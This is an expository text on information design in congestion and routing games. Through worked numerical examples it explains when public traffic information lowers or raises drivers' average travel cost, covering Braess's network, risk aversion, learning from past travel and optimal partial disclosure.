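An increase in drivers' belief that there is an accident also moves more traffic when that belief is low. Raising it from 0 to 0.2 moves 7.8 per cent of drivers off road 1, and raising it from 0.8 to 1 moves 3.5 per cent. When the belief is high, fewer drivers use road 1, so a steeper slope adds less to its cost.

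### When a road enters or leaves use

Both roads always carry traffic in this example, because an empty road takes 20 minutes and the other would then take longer. Wu and Amin note that lane closures work this way, since they hardly slow an empty road but make congestion much worse. Other events lengthen the journey even on an empty road. Suppose the accident also forces a detour that adds 5 minutes to road 1. The flow on road 1 becomes (2 − 5q)/(3 + 2q), which falls to zero at a belief of 0.4. At that belief and above, everybody uses road 2, which takes 22 minutes, so a message that produces a belief of 0.5 leads to the same traffic as one that produces certainty. The cost curve therefore rises up to a belief of 0.4, has a kink there, and is flat afterwards.

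Griesbach and colleagues give an example with three parallel roads, two states and a demand of 1. In state 1 the upper road costs 5 + 2x, the middle road 3 and the lower road 2x. In state 2 the upper road costs 2x, the middle road 3 and the lower road 4 + 2x. If q is the probability drivers assign to state 2, the expected costs are 5(1 − q) + 2x, 3 and 4q + 2x. Equating the expected costs of the roads in use gives the following equilibria.

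| Belief q | Upper road | Middle road | Lower road | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 + 4q |
| 1/4 to 2/5 | 0 | (4q − 1)/2 | (3 − 4q)/2 | 3 |
| 2/5 to 3/4 | (5q − 2)/2 | (1 − q)/2 | (3 − 4q)/2 | 3 |
| 3/4 to 4/5 | (5q − 2)/2 | (4 − 5q)/2 | 0 | 3 |
| 4/5 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 − 5q |

Drivers start using the middle road at a belief of 1/4, when the lower road's expected cost with all the traffic on it reaches 3. They start using the upper road at 2/5, when its expected free-flow cost falls to 3. The lower road empties at 3/4 and the middle road at 4/5. The flows change slope at all four beliefs, but the equilibrium cost changes slope only at 1/4 and 4/5, because the middle road keeps everyone's expected cost at 3 from 1/4 to 4/5. In that range, news can move all the traffic from the lower road to the upper one without changing anyone's expected cost.

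Griesbach and colleagues prove that equilibrium flows and costs are also piecewise linear in the belief on every network with one origin and one destination, if each edge's cost is a linear function of its flow plus a constant and the state changes only the free-flow costs. For a given set of routes in use, the equilibrium conditions are linear equations, and the belief changes only their constant terms. The solution therefore changes linearly with the belief until a route enters or leaves use. In the accident example, the belief changes a slope, so the flow follows a curve.

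### Drivers who disagree about the prior

The reduction to expected costs works only if all drivers share the same prior. Suppose half the drivers think accidents happen on 10 per cent of days and the other half think 30 per cent. After the message "delays" under the earlier rule, Bayes' rule raises their probabilities of an accident to 0.31 and 0.63. The first group prefers road 1 as long as the flow on that road is below 0.553, and the second as long as it is below 0.469. In equilibrium the first group all takes road 1 and the second all takes road 2. The flow on road 1 is 0.5, the same as with a common prior of 0.2, but each group believes that the other has chosen the slower road.

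With no public signal, the same disagreement changes the flow on road 1 from 0.588 to 0.556. An equilibrium still exists and its loads are unique, because the results for agents with different costs on parallel roads apply. But no single set of expected costs describes all drivers. Full disclosure removes this difference, because drivers who thought both states possible become certain of the same state.

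Hu and Ferguson (2026), in *Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian Congestion Games*, study how far drivers' beliefs can differ from a planner's before drivers stop following the planner's route recommendations. In one of their examples, road 1 costs 0 in the first state and 2 in the second, while road 2 costs 2 and 1. If the planner always recommends road 1, drivers comply only if they give the first state a probability of at least 1/3. So if the planner's own prior is exactly 1/3, drivers who give that state even a slightly lower probability will not comply. But if the planner recommends the equilibrium of whichever state is true, drivers comply whatever their priors, because the advice is right in every state.

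### Drivers who dislike uncertainty

Many people would accept a longer average journey to avoid the risk of a very long one. de Palma, Lindsey and Picard (2008), in *Risk aversion, the value of information and traffic equilibrium*, calculate how this affects traffic when 10,000 drivers choose between two roads. The risky road takes 20 minutes on good days, however many drivers use it. On bad days, which are one in five, it takes 25[1 + (n/8,000)²] minutes when n drivers use it. The safe road takes 25[1 + (n/10,000)²] minutes on all days when n drivers use it.

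If drivers were risk-neutral and did not know the day's conditions, 8,000 would take the risky road, and both roads would take 26 minutes on average. De Palma and colleagues instead let risk aversion vary across drivers, with a spread based on earlier estimates. Only 6,654 drivers then take the risky road, which takes 20 minutes on good days and 42.3 on bad ones, or 24.5 on average. The safe road takes 27.8 minutes, so its users accept a journey more than three minutes longer on average because it is predictable. The indifferent driver considers a certain 27.8 minutes as good as the gamble between 20 and 42.3.

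Risk aversion shortens the average journey here, from 26 minutes to about 25.6, because fewer drivers take the risky road, which makes it less congested on bad days. Risk aversion can also lengthen journeys. Nikolova and Stier-Moses (2014), in *The Burden of Risk Aversion in Mean-Risk Selfish Routing*, consider drivers who minimise the mean travel time plus γ times its variance. On parallel roads, the total expected delay is at most 1 + γκ times what it would be for risk-neutral drivers, where κ is the largest ratio of variance to mean on any road. Suppose one road takes 10 minutes on average with a variance of 2, another takes exactly 12, and γ is 1. The mean plus variance is 12 on both roads, so everyone may take the second. Journeys then take 12 minutes instead of an average of 10, which is the largest increase the bound allows, since κ is 0.2. The bound rises to 1 + 2γκ on Braess's network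 and can be larger on bigger networks, but it doesn't depend on the shape of the cost functions.

Public information about costs can shorten the average journey but leave some risk-averse drivers worse off. With full disclosure in the example from de Palma and colleagues, everybody takes the risky road on good days. On bad days 4,444 drivers take it and the rest take the safe road, and the journey takes 32.7 minutes on either road. The average journey falls to 22.5 minutes. But the most cautious drivers, whose journey used to take 27.8 minutes every day, now face either 20 or 32.7 minutes, because others crowd onto the safe road on bad days. Nearly 10 per cent of all drivers, and more than a quarter of those who used the safe road before, end up worse off. If the median driver were four times as risk-averse, more than 20 per cent would. When all drivers are risk-neutral, nobody loses in this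 example.

In some cases the equilibrium with risk-averse drivers is still a standard Wardrop equilibrium. Cominetti and Torrico (2013), in *Additive consistency of risk measures and its application to risk-averse routing*, show that this holds if all drivers value a random time T at

(1/β) ln E[exp(βT)],

where E is the expected value and β measures risk aversion, and if the travel times of different roads are independent. The value of a route is then the sum of the values of its roads. In place of its expected cost, each road gets the certain time that drivers consider equally good, and the equilibrium again minimises a potential if these values rise with load.

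In the accident example with β = 1, the flow on road 1 without news is 0.553 instead of 0.588. Risk-neutral drivers would produce the same flow if they thought the probability of an accident was 0.31, so an analyst cannot tell from the flow alone whether drivers are cautious or pessimistic.

Under other ways of valuing risk, the value of a route is not the sum of the values of its roads. Drivers who judge a trip by its mean plus its standard deviation prefer a road with mean 11 and variance 1 to one with mean 10 and variance 5, since 12 is less than 12.2. If both roads lead to an unavoidable further stretch with mean 10 and variance 2, the totals become 22.7 and 22.6, and the preference reverses. Independence is also a strong assumption when a single state, such as snow, slows several roads at once. Neither problem arises with separate parallel roads, because each route is a single road.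 Cominetti and Torrico note that if drivers differ in β, equilibria still exist but a potential is unlikely.

### Learning from past travel

Drivers also learn about costs from earlier journeys. If accidents are independent from day to day, they can learn how common accidents are, but not whether there is one today. If the state lasts, as after damage to a bridge, they can learn it from past travel. Macault, Scarsini and Tomala (2020) model this case in *Social Learning in Nonatomic Routing Games*. Each day a new group of drivers forms a Wardrop equilibrium under expected costs. The loads and the costs then become public, but only for the roads that carried traffic.

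Drivers may therefore never learn a road's true cost. Suppose road 1 costs x, and road 2 costs either x or x + 10, with equal probability. If demand is 4 every day, all drivers take road 1 at a cost of 4, since road 2 has an expected free-flow cost of 5, and no one learns which cost road 2 has. If it is x, informed drivers would split equally between the roads and each bear a cost of 2, so ignorance permanently doubles everyone's cost. But if demand ever exceeds 5, some drivers try road 2, and everyone learns its true cost from the result.

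Macault and colleagues give general conditions under which variable demand makes traffic end up as if drivers knew the true state. The network must be series-parallel, meaning it can be built from single roads by joining pieces end to end or side by side. The cost of each road must rise without limit as its load approaches capacity. If every demand up to the network's capacity can occur, drivers eventually learn the true state. If only demands very close to capacity are sure to recur, drivers may never identify the state, but traffic still ends up as if they had.

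On any network that is not series-parallel, some cost functions prevent drivers from learning the costs, whatever the distribution of demand. Suppose that the cross-link in Braess's network has a delay of either 0 or 10 minutes, with equal probability, so drivers expect 5. The cross-link leads to a final road that half the drivers already use. Heavy demand puts drivers on every route in a series-parallel network, but here it also crowds that final road, which makes the cross-link less attractive. Nobody tries the cross-link at any level of demand, although informed drivers would use it on quiet days when it is clear.

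Random variation in travel times can also mislead drivers. Wu and Amin keep demand constant and add noise to each day's costs. They prove that the belief and the loads converge with probability 1, and that drivers end up with correct expectations about the roads they use, but not necessarily about the others. In their example, drivers share one road and then choose between two. If they believe that one of the two has at least a 0.2 probability of being damaged, they avoid it and never discover that it is sound. Their journeys then cost 12 instead of 11.5. This can happen even if their initial belief is only 0.1, because one day that is slow by chance may push it above 0.2.

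Learning is complete if the state does not affect free-flow costs. A lasting lane closure on road 1 of the accident example would meet this condition, so drivers would keep using both roads and learn about the closure. For roads that drivers avoid, Wu and Amin suggest sensors, test drives or payments to drivers who try them.

*Endogenous Information in Routing Games* (Alqithami, 2026) studies travellers who choose only among routes that they remember or that a navigation service shows them. In Pigou's example, if half the drivers forget the narrow road, the average cost falls from 1 to the optimal 3/4, and reminding everyone would raise it back to 1.

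## When public information lowers average cost and when it raises it

In the accident example from Wu and colleagues, a report that always reveals the state shortens the average journey by three seconds, from 20.824 minutes to 20.773. In other examples, an equally accurate report lengthens the average journey. One can predict which will happen from the cost curve C(q), the average cost per agent in the equilibrium that a belief q produces.

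### The cost curve and the straight line

Suppose there are two states, and the second has a prior probability of p. With no disclosure, agents hold the belief p every day and the average cost is C(p). With full disclosure, they are certain of the second state on a fraction p of days and certain of the first on the rest, so the average cost is

(1 − p) C(0) + p C(1).

As p goes from 0 to 1, this expression traces a straight line from one end of the curve to the other. Full disclosure therefore lowers the average cost if the curve lies above the line at the prior, and raises it if the curve lies below. With more than two states, one compares C at the prior with the prior-weighted average of C over the beliefs that put probability 1 on a single state. The comparison assumes that the prior is correct, which means that agents on average bear the cost they expect.

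A concave curve, whose slope falls from left to right, lies on or above the line joining its ends at every prior, and a convex curve, whose slope rises, lies on or below it. In the accident example, C(q) = 22 − 4/(3 + 2q), where q is the probability of an accident. This curve is concave because its slope, 8/(3 + 2q)², falls from 0.89 at q = 0 to 0.32 at q = 1. Its value is 20.667 minutes at q = 0 and 21.2 minutes at q = 1. Accidents happen on one day in five, so the line is at 0.8 × 20.667 + 0.2 × 21.2 = 20.773 minutes, while the curve is at 20.824. The gap would be widest, at 0.068 minutes, if accidents happened on 44 per cent of days.

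News of the accident saves more time if the accident also adds a 5-minute detour to road 1. Without news, 29 per cent of drivers still take that road every day, and the average journey is 21.41 minutes. With full disclosure, nobody takes it after an accident, and the average falls by 29 seconds to 20.93 minutes.

In the original accident example, a planner who knew the state and could direct every driver could not improve on 20.773 minutes. Both roads take 20 minutes when empty, and the rest of each road's cost is proportional to its load, so the equilibrium in each state is also the system optimum, as in the earlier example with costs x and 2x. The same holds on parallel roads with equal free-flow costs if the rest of each cost is a constant times the same power of the load, such as x⁴, and the information is only about the constants. Full disclosure then cannot raise the average cost.

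### When news changes nothing

Now suppose the uncertainty is about free-flow costs. If two roads have straight-line costs and both stay in use, the common cost derived earlier is (a₁a₂ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)/(a₁ + a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are the slopes and b₁ and b₂ the expected free-flow costs. Beliefs affect only b₁ and b₂, and the formula is linear in both, so the cost curve is a straight line and news leaves the average cost unchanged. *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como, 2025) extends this result beyond two roads, showing that full information and no information give the same average cost if travel times are affine and all routes stay in use.

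Public information about delays still changes which road drivers take. Let x be the share of drivers on road 1, which takes 20 + 10x minutes, plus a 10-minute delay on half of all days, and let road 2 take 20 + 15(1 − x) minutes.

| Day | Share on road 1 without news | Average journey without news | Share on road 1 with news | Average journey with news | Optimal share on road 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
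| No delay | 0.4 | 27 | 0.6 | 26 | 0.6 |
| Delay | 0.4 | 31 | 0.2 | 32 | 0.4 |

Both averages over all days are 29 minutes. The news moves traffic to where a planner would want it on days with no delay, but it moves too many people off road 1 on days with a delay.

When the free-flow cost of road 1 rises by D, informed drivers reduce its share by D/(a₁ + a₂), but the optimal reduction is only half as large. Drivers compare only their own costs on the two roads, while a planner also counts the congestion that each switching driver adds to road 2 and removes from road 1, so the planner would move fewer drivers. Informed drivers therefore overshoot the optimal change by as much as uninformed drivers, who do not respond, fall short of it. With affine costs, the total cost is a quadratic function of the flow, so the two errors raise it by the same amount on average.

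### Networks where full disclosure is always best

The cost curve has a kink at any belief where a road drops out of use. With one origin, one destination, affine costs and uncertainty only about free-flow costs, Griesbach and colleagues prove that these kinks always make the curve concave if the network is series-parallel. Full disclosure is then at least as good as any other public signal, whatever the prior. They also prove that no other network has this property for all such costs.

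A series-parallel network is one built from single roads by joining pieces end to end or side by side. Parallel roads and the two-stage trip over the bridge are both examples.

The earlier example of three parallel roads illustrates the proof. At belief q, the upper road costs 5(1 − q) + 2x, the middle road costs 3, and the lower road costs 4q + 2x, where x is each road's own load.

1. Choose a set of roads and require all of them to cost the same, even if this is not the equilibrium. The equations are linear, so the resulting cost is a linear function of q. The lower road alone gives 2 + 4q and the upper road alone gives 7 − 5q. The upper and lower roads together give 3.5 − 0.5q, and any set with the middle road gives 3.
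2. If the set is wrong for some belief, the solution either leaves out a road that would be cheaper or assigns a negative flow to a road. At q = 0, for instance, the upper and lower roads can cost the same only if the upper road carries −0.75 and the lower road 1.75.
3. On a series-parallel network, one can correct such an error without raising the cost at that belief. Dropping the upper road at q = 0 lowers the cost from 3.5 to 2. For larger networks, the argument follows the way the network was built. If two pieces lie end to end, their costs add up, so an improvement in one lowers the total. If they lie side by side, the improved piece draws traffic from the other, which then also costs less.
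4. The true equilibrium cost is therefore the lowest of all the linear functions. The lowest of several straight lines is concave, because moving to the right one can only switch to a line with a smaller slope.

In the example, C(q) is the lowest of 2 + 4q, 3 and 7 − 5q, since 3.5 − 0.5q is never the lowest. If both states are equally likely, the average cost is 3 without news and 2 with full disclosure. Disclosure lowers the average cost only because drivers stop using the middle road when their belief q is near 0 or 1.

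*Information Design for Congestion Games with Unknown Demand* proves that the same networks guarantee the result when costs are known but demand is uncertain. In the earlier example with 1,000 drivers on half of all days and 3,000 on the other half, the average trip takes 2.2 minutes if drivers don't know the demand. If they do know it, they all take the congestible road on quiet days, and each trip takes 1 minute. On busy days both roads take 2.2 minutes. A quarter of all trips are on quiet days, so the average trip takes 1.9 minutes.

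### Braess's network

The simplest network that is not series-parallel has an origin, a destination and two towns, A and B, between them. The roads from the origin to A and from B to the destination each have cost x at load x. The roads from the origin to B and from A to the destination each have cost 1 at any load. A shortcut runs from A to B. Demand is 1. Dietrich Braess described the effect of such a shortcut in 1968.

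If the shortcut is closed, half the drivers travel through A and half through B, and everyone's cost is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. If the shortcut is open and free, everyone goes from the origin to A, across to B and on to the destination. Each of the two congestible roads then carries all the traffic, so everyone's cost is 2, a third higher than with the shortcut closed. Nobody gains by returning to an old route, because its cost is now also 1 + 1 = 2.

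Traffic in New York eased when the city closed 42nd Street for Earth Day in 1990, and people have used Braess's argument to explain such cases. But closing a road may also discourage some trips. After a fire destroyed a bridge in Rouen in 2012, the other bridges became busier, but the total number of cars crossing the city's bridges fell.

Griesbach and colleagues adapt the network to study public information by keeping the shortcut open and making its cost uncertain. The shortcut costs 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2. If drivers believe it costs 1 with probability q, its expected cost is q.

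- If q is 1/2 or more, nobody uses the shortcut. The trip costs 1.5.
- If q is below 1/2, a share q of drivers takes each of the two old routes and the remaining 1 − 2q take the shortcut. Each congestible road carries 1 − q, so every trip costs 2 − q.

The cost curve falls from 2 to 1.5 as q rises to 1/2 and is flat afterwards, so it is convex. Without news, the average cost is 1.5. With full disclosure, it is 2 on the days when the shortcut is free and 1.5 on the others, an average of 1.75. On the days when the shortcut costs 1, the news makes no difference because drivers avoid it anyway. When it is free, each driver who hears the news has a reason to use it, and everyone's cost rises by 0.5 as a result. The curve lies below the line joining its endpoints at every prior other than 0 and 1, so full disclosure raises the average cost at all of those priors. *On Information Controls* (2026)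 suggests a related reading of Braess's original example, in which the shortcut has always existed and drivers only now learn about it.

This example also completes the proof of the theorem. Every network that is not series-parallel contains a copy of Braess's network, possibly with extra roads along its routes. Griesbach and colleagues give the main roads of this copy the costs above, the extra roads zero cost, and every road outside the copy a cost so high that no one uses it. Full disclosure then raises the average cost from 1.5 to 1.75 on the larger network as well.

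### Costs that rise faster and faster

Even on two parallel roads, full disclosure can raise the average cost if costs are not affine. In an example from Griesbach and colleagues, one road costs x² and the other x² + 1, and drivers consider either road equally likely to be the better one. Without information, half the drivers take each road, and the expected cost is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. With full disclosure, everybody takes the better road, which then costs 1, as much as the empty road, so the average cost rises to 1.

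If q is the probability that road 1 is the worse road, a share 1 − q of drivers takes it and C(q) = 1 − q + q². This curve is convex, so full disclosure raises the average cost at every prior except 0 and 1. If the costs are x and x + 1 instead, the flows are the same, but C(q) is 1 at every belief and news changes nothing. The difference lies in how far informed drivers overshoot the optimum:

| Costs | Share on the better road without news | Optimal share | Share with news | Cost without news | Optimal cost | Cost with news |
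|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and x + 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 | 1 |
| x² and x² + 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.667 | 1 |

When costs are linear, informed drivers move twice as far from an even split as a planner would move them. When costs are quadratic, they move three times as far, because the congestion each driver imposes on others is larger relative to the driver's own cost. Planners commonly use the fourth power, and with costs of x⁴ and x⁴ + 1, information raises the average cost from 0.5625 to 1. If costs rise at a decreasing rate, as √x does, information lowers the average from 1.207 to 1.

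In these examples, bad news about one road is good news about the other. News about conditions that affect both roads alike, such as snow, can also raise costs. Lindsey, Daniel and colleagues (2014), in *Pre-trip information and route-choice decisions with stochastic travel conditions*, studied two roads whose free-flow times or capacities vary unpredictably. They found that information is more likely to make travellers worse off when

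- free-flow costs differ appreciably between the roads;
- cost functions are convex;
- shocks are of similar size on both roads;
- conditions on the two roads are strongly and positively correlated.

A small example meets all four conditions. Road 1 costs kx² and road 2 costs 1 + kx², where x is the load on the road and k is 1 on dry days and 3 on snowy ones. Dry and snowy days are equally likely. Setting the two costs equal gives a share of 1/2 + 1/(2k) of drivers on road 1 and a common cost of (k + 2 + 1/k)/4.

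Without public information, drivers choose roads using the average value k = 2. Three quarters of them take road 1, and the average cost is 1.125. With full disclosure, everyone takes road 1 on dry days at a cost of 1, and two thirds take it on snowy days at a cost of 1.333. The average cost over both kinds of day is 1.167, which is 0.042 higher than without the information.

The news lowers the average cost on snowy days from 1.5625 to 1.333 by moving some drivers off the congested road, but raises it on dry days from 0.6875 to 1. Drivers who know that the roads are dry take road 1 until congestion cancels its free-flow advantage, whereas a planner would put only two thirds of them there. Without the news, three quarters of drivers take road 1, which is much closer to the planner's share.

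Changing one feature of the example at a time removes the harm:

| Version | Cost without news | Cost with news |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.125 | 1.167 |
| Both roads cost kx² | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Roads cost kx and 1 + kx | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| k varies independently on the two roads | 1.125 | 1.120 |
| k varies on road 2 only, and is always 2 on road 1 | 1.125 | 1.119 |

If k instead varies only on road 1, news barely changes the average cost, raising it from 1.125 to 1.1255. So the conditions only make harm more likely, and the size of the effect depends on the details. In a companion paper with the same main title, Rapoport, Gisches and colleagues (2014) predict that information raises total expected travel costs with unequal free-flow costs, convex cost functions and perfectly correlated capacities, and lowers them with independent capacities. They found support for both predictions in the laboratory.

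According to *Effect of Pre-Trip Information in a Traffic Network with Stochastic Travel Conditions* (2025), which extends the model to different attitudes to risk, Lindsey and colleagues showed that information always helps if costs are linear in the load and capacities vary independently. The formula for the common cost on two roads makes this easy to check. Let g = b₂ − b₁ be the free-flow advantage of road 1, with g zero or positive. The common cost is then

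b₁ + a₁(a₂ + g)/(a₁ + a₂).

If one slope is fixed, the average cost is concave in the other, even when road 2 falls out of use. Revealing a₁ therefore lowers the average cost or leaves it unchanged. If the slopes are independent, drivers learn nothing about a₂ from a₁, so revealing a₂ as well has the same kind of effect. If both slopes always rise and fall in the same proportion, the average cost is linear in that proportion as long as both roads are in use, so revealing the slopes leaves it unchanged, as in the third row of the table.

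### Uncertain slopes and captive drivers

The theorem on series-parallel networks also requires that only free-flow costs be uncertain. In the accident example the slope was uncertain and news still helped, but news does not always help in such cases. Griesbach and colleagues give an example with two parallel roads. In state 1, road 1 costs 1 and road 2 has a cost equal to its load. In state 2, road 1 has a cost equal to its load and road 2 costs 2. With full disclosure, everybody takes the road whose cost equals its load, so the cost is 1 in both states, as on the narrow road in Pigou's example.

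Suppose state 2 has probability 1/4. Uninformed drivers divide equally between the roads, because the expected cost is then 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875 on road 1 and 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.875 on road 2. Full disclosure therefore raises the average cost from 0.875 to 1. If state 2 instead has probability 1/2 or more, uninformed drivers all take road 1 and their average cost is 1, the same as under full disclosure, but a partial signal can lower it.

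The theorem also fails if some drivers have fewer options than others, even on two parallel roads with affine costs and uncertain free-flow costs. In another example from Griesbach and colleagues, half the drivers can use only road 1 and the other half can use either road. The two states are equally likely.

| | Road 1 | Road 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | x | 1 |
| State 2 | x + 1 | 1/2 |
| Expected cost | x + 1/2 | 3/4 |

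Without information about the state, the drivers who have a choice all take road 2, at an expected cost of 0.75. The captive drivers on road 1 bear an expected cost of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the average is 0.875. With full disclosure, the drivers who have a choice take road 1 in state 1, and everyone bears a cost of 1. In state 2 they take road 2 at a cost of 0.5, and the captive drivers bear 1.5. The average cost is 1 in both states.

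Only the captive drivers are worse off, with their expected cost rising from 1 to 1.25. The other drivers' expected cost stays at 0.75, the average of 1 in one state and 0.5 in the other. When these drivers move to road 1 in state 1, they save nothing because road 1 becomes as costly as road 2, but they raise the captive drivers' cost from 0.5 to 1.

### Choosing when to leave

In all these examples, drivers choose only a route, but people who hear a traffic forecast may also leave earlier or later. De Palma, Arnott and Lindsey (1991) modelled a morning rush hour in which commuters choose a departure time and one of two routes whose capacities are random. In their model, perfect information about the capacities lowers expected travel costs. Imperfect information may not, because drivers can respond by changing their departure times in ways that worsen congestion.

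Arnott, de Palma and Lindsey reached a similar result in *Information And Usage Of Free-Access Congestible Facilities* for any facility that is free to use and whose capacity and demand fluctuate. Users are better off on average with perfect information than with none, but imperfect information can make them worse off by concentrating their arrival times.

A two-stage journey shows that perfect information can lower average cost when imperfect information raises it, even if departure times are fixed. The first stage is the accident example with the 5-minute detour, and the second is the pair of roads that cost x² and x² + 1 minutes. Conditions on the two stages are independent.

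| Report | First stage | Second stage | Whole journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.41 | 0.75 | 22.16 |
| Second stage only | 21.41 | 1.00 | 22.41 |
| Both stages | 20.93 | 1.00 | 21.93 |

A report on both stages shortens the average journey by about 14 seconds, but a report on the second stage alone lengthens it by 15.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The value of partial and full pre-trip information under stochastic demand*, model commuters choosing when to depart through a bottleneck, a stretch of road that lets through only a limited number of vehicles an hour. The bottleneck's capacity and the number of commuters (demand) vary from day to day. Telling commuters both the capacity and the demand never raises their travel costs. Telling them only one can raise costs if capacity and demand are moderately correlated, but not if they are uncorrelated. Information about capacity generally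 leads to lower costs than information about demand.

*The Value of Pre-trip Information on Departure Time and Route Choice* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2021) found that even complete and accurate information can raise costs when travellers choose between two routes and free-flow times vary as well as capacities. For the case where people can also decide not to travel, *Information and Usage of Free-Access Congestible Facilities with Stochastic Capacity and Demand* (1996) shows that better information raises expected welfare if demand and costs both have constant elasticities. This means that a 1 per cent change in cost always changes demand by a fixed percentage, and a 1 per cent change in the number of users always changes cost by a fixed percentage. Without constant elasticities, information can lower welfare.

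### Why a population can lose from free information

A single decision-maker never loses from free information. Suppose one haulier controls all the traffic and chooses the flow with the lowest expected total cost. For any fixed flow, this cost is a linear function of the belief. The haulier picks the lowest of these lines at each belief, so the resulting cost curve is concave, as in step 4 of the proof above. The haulier can always ignore the news and send the lorries where they would have gone anyway. Wu and colleagues credit the general result to David Blackwell, who showed in 1953 that a more informative signal never leaves a single decision-maker worse off.

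A driver can ignore public information but cannot make other drivers ignore it. When the shortcut in Braess's network has zero cost, a driver who stays on an old route has a cost of 2 because everyone else has moved to the shortcut. Informed drivers, like uninformed ones, compare their own costs on each route and ignore the delay they impose on others. Public information lets them pursue their own interests more precisely, which makes them all worse off if those interests lead traffic away from the optimum.

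For any belief, the equilibrium is the flow that a single agent controlling all the traffic would choose to minimise the expected potential instead of the expected total cost. Public news therefore never raises the expected potential. In the Braess example, the expected potential is 1.25 without news. With full disclosure, the potential is 1 when the shortcut is free and 1.25 when it costs 1, so its average falls to 1.125, but the average cost rises from 1.5 to 1.75. In the original accident example, the same flow minimises both the potential and the total cost, so news that lowers one also lowers the other.

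The price of anarchy limits how much full disclosure can raise the average cost. If costs are affine, the informed equilibrium costs at most 4/3 of the optimum in each state, and the uninformed equilibrium costs at least as much as the optimum. Full disclosure can therefore raise the average cost by at most a third on any network, and it raises it by a sixth in the Braess example.

As with known costs, tolls that make drivers face marginal costs can remove the harm from public information. In the example with costs of x² and x² + 1, the marginal costs are 3x² and 3x² + 1. With these tolls, two thirds of informed drivers take the better road, which is the optimal split. Excluding toll payments, the information then lowers the average cost from 0.75 to 0.667, whereas without tolls it raises the average cost to 1.

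Ferguson, Brown and Marden (2022), in *Avoiding Unintended Consequences*, prove that on parallel roads with polynomial costs, truthful public signals without tolls can raise or lower the total cost, and for some priors every informative signal raises it. With well-designed tolls, signals never raise it. In their numerical example, finer information makes traffic steadily worse without tolls and improves it with them.

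The toll may have to change with conditions. In the x² example, a fixed toll that is the same on both roads would not change drivers' choices, so the news would still raise the average cost to 1. De Palma and Lindsey (1995), in *Information, Welfare and Usage of Congestible Facilities Under Different Pricing Regimes*, studied a model in which the number of users responds to the price. They found that better information can reduce welfare if access is free or the price is uniform, but always improves it if the price responds to conditions.

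## How much to disclose: choosing the public signal

A sender can also reveal only part of what it knows. In the accident example, if the navigation service announces "delays" after every accident and on a quarter of normal days, drivers put the probability of an accident at 0.5 on the 40 per cent of days with an announcement and at 0 on the rest. The average journey then takes 0.4 × 21 + 0.6 × 20.667 = 20.8 minutes, compared with 20.824 minutes without news and 20.773 with full disclosure. In other games, partial disclosure gives a lower average cost than either full disclosure or none.

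### Splitting the prior

A set of beliefs can come from a rule if and only if it averages back to the prior. To produce a belief q with probability w, the sender sends the message in state s with probability w × q(s)/p(s), where p is the prior. For a belief of 0.5 in an accident, produced with probability 0.4, this gives 0.4 × 0.5/0.2 = 1 after an accident and 0.4 × 0.5/0.8 = 0.25 on a normal day, which is the rule above.

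With two states, a rule with two messages picks two points on the cost curve C(q), and its average cost is the height, at the prior, of the straight line between them. The lowest cost any rule can reach is the value at the prior of the largest convex function that nowhere exceeds C. The graph of this function has the shape of a string pulled tight beneath the curve from one end to the other. If the string touches the curve at the prior, disclosing nothing is best. If it lies below the curve there, the best rule produces the two beliefs, one on each side of the prior, where the string next meets the curve. When C is concave, the string is a straight line between the ends, so full disclosure is best. When C is convex, as in the Braess example with the uncertain shortcut, the string follows the curve, so no rule does better than disclosing nothing.

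Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow developed this method in 2011 for a sender who tries to persuade one person. Das, Kamenica and Mirka applied it to congestion in *Reducing Congestion Through Information Design* (2025, first appeared in 2017). The same method works with more than two states, though the curve becomes a surface, and the sender never needs more messages than there are states.

### A case where partial disclosure is best

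Griesbach and colleagues show this with their uncertain-slope example. In state 1, road 1 costs 1 and road 2 costs its load. In state 2, road 1 costs its load and road 2 costs 2. The states are now equally likely. Let q be the probability of state 2 and x the share of drivers on road 2.

1. Road 1 has expected cost (1 − q) + q(1 − x) = 1 − qx, and road 2 has expected cost (1 − q)x + 2q. They are equal at x = 1 − 2q. This gives C(q) = 1 − q + 2q² for q up to 1/2. Beyond that, everyone takes road 1 and C(q) = 1.
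2. At the ends and at the prior, C(0) = C(1) = C(1/2) = 1, so full disclosure and no disclosure both cost 1. Between 0 and 1/2 the curve dips below 1, and the string uses this dip.
3. The string follows the curve from q = 0 to some belief b, then runs straight to the point at q = 1. At b the line must have the slope of the curve, so (b − 2b²)/(1 − b) = 4b − 1. This simplifies to 2b² − 4b + 1 = 0, and b = 1 − 1/√2 ≈ 0.293.
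4. The sender therefore produces the beliefs 0.293 and 1. They average to 1/2 if the first has probability 0.707. The sender achieves this by sending the message "state 1" always in state 1 and with probability √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414 in state 2.
5. The average cost is 0.707 × C(0.293) + 0.293 × 1 = 0.707 × 0.879 + 0.293 ≈ 0.914.

No other rule gives a lower average of C. The line through the two chosen points lies on or below the curve at every belief, so the average of C under any rule is at least the height of the line at the prior, which is 0.914.

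| State | Message | Probability | Share on road 2 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "State 1" | 0.500 | 0.414 | 0.757 |
| 2 | "State 1" | 0.207 | 0.414 | 1.172 |
| 2 | "State 2" | 0.293 | 0 | 1 |

When drivers know that state 1 holds, they all take road 2 and gain nothing from it. A 29 per cent risk that road 2 costs 2 keeps more than half of them on road 1, close to the even split that a planner would choose. The drawback is that some drivers take road 2 when it does cost 2. A planner who directed every driver would reach 0.875, so the rule closes about two thirds of the gap. Ambrogio and colleagues study private recommendations because public information is inefficient in routing games.

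The preprint by Griesbach and colleagues gives the probability of the message "state 1" in state 2 as 1/4, not 0.414. With 1/4, the belief is 0.2 and the average cost is 0.625 × 0.88 + 0.375 = 0.925, which is lower than at either extreme but is not the minimum.

The same two beliefs are best for every prior above 0.293. For example, if state 2 has prior probability 0.8, the sender says "state 1" on 10 per cent of state-2 days, and the average cost is 0.966. For priors of 0.293 or less, saying nothing is best.

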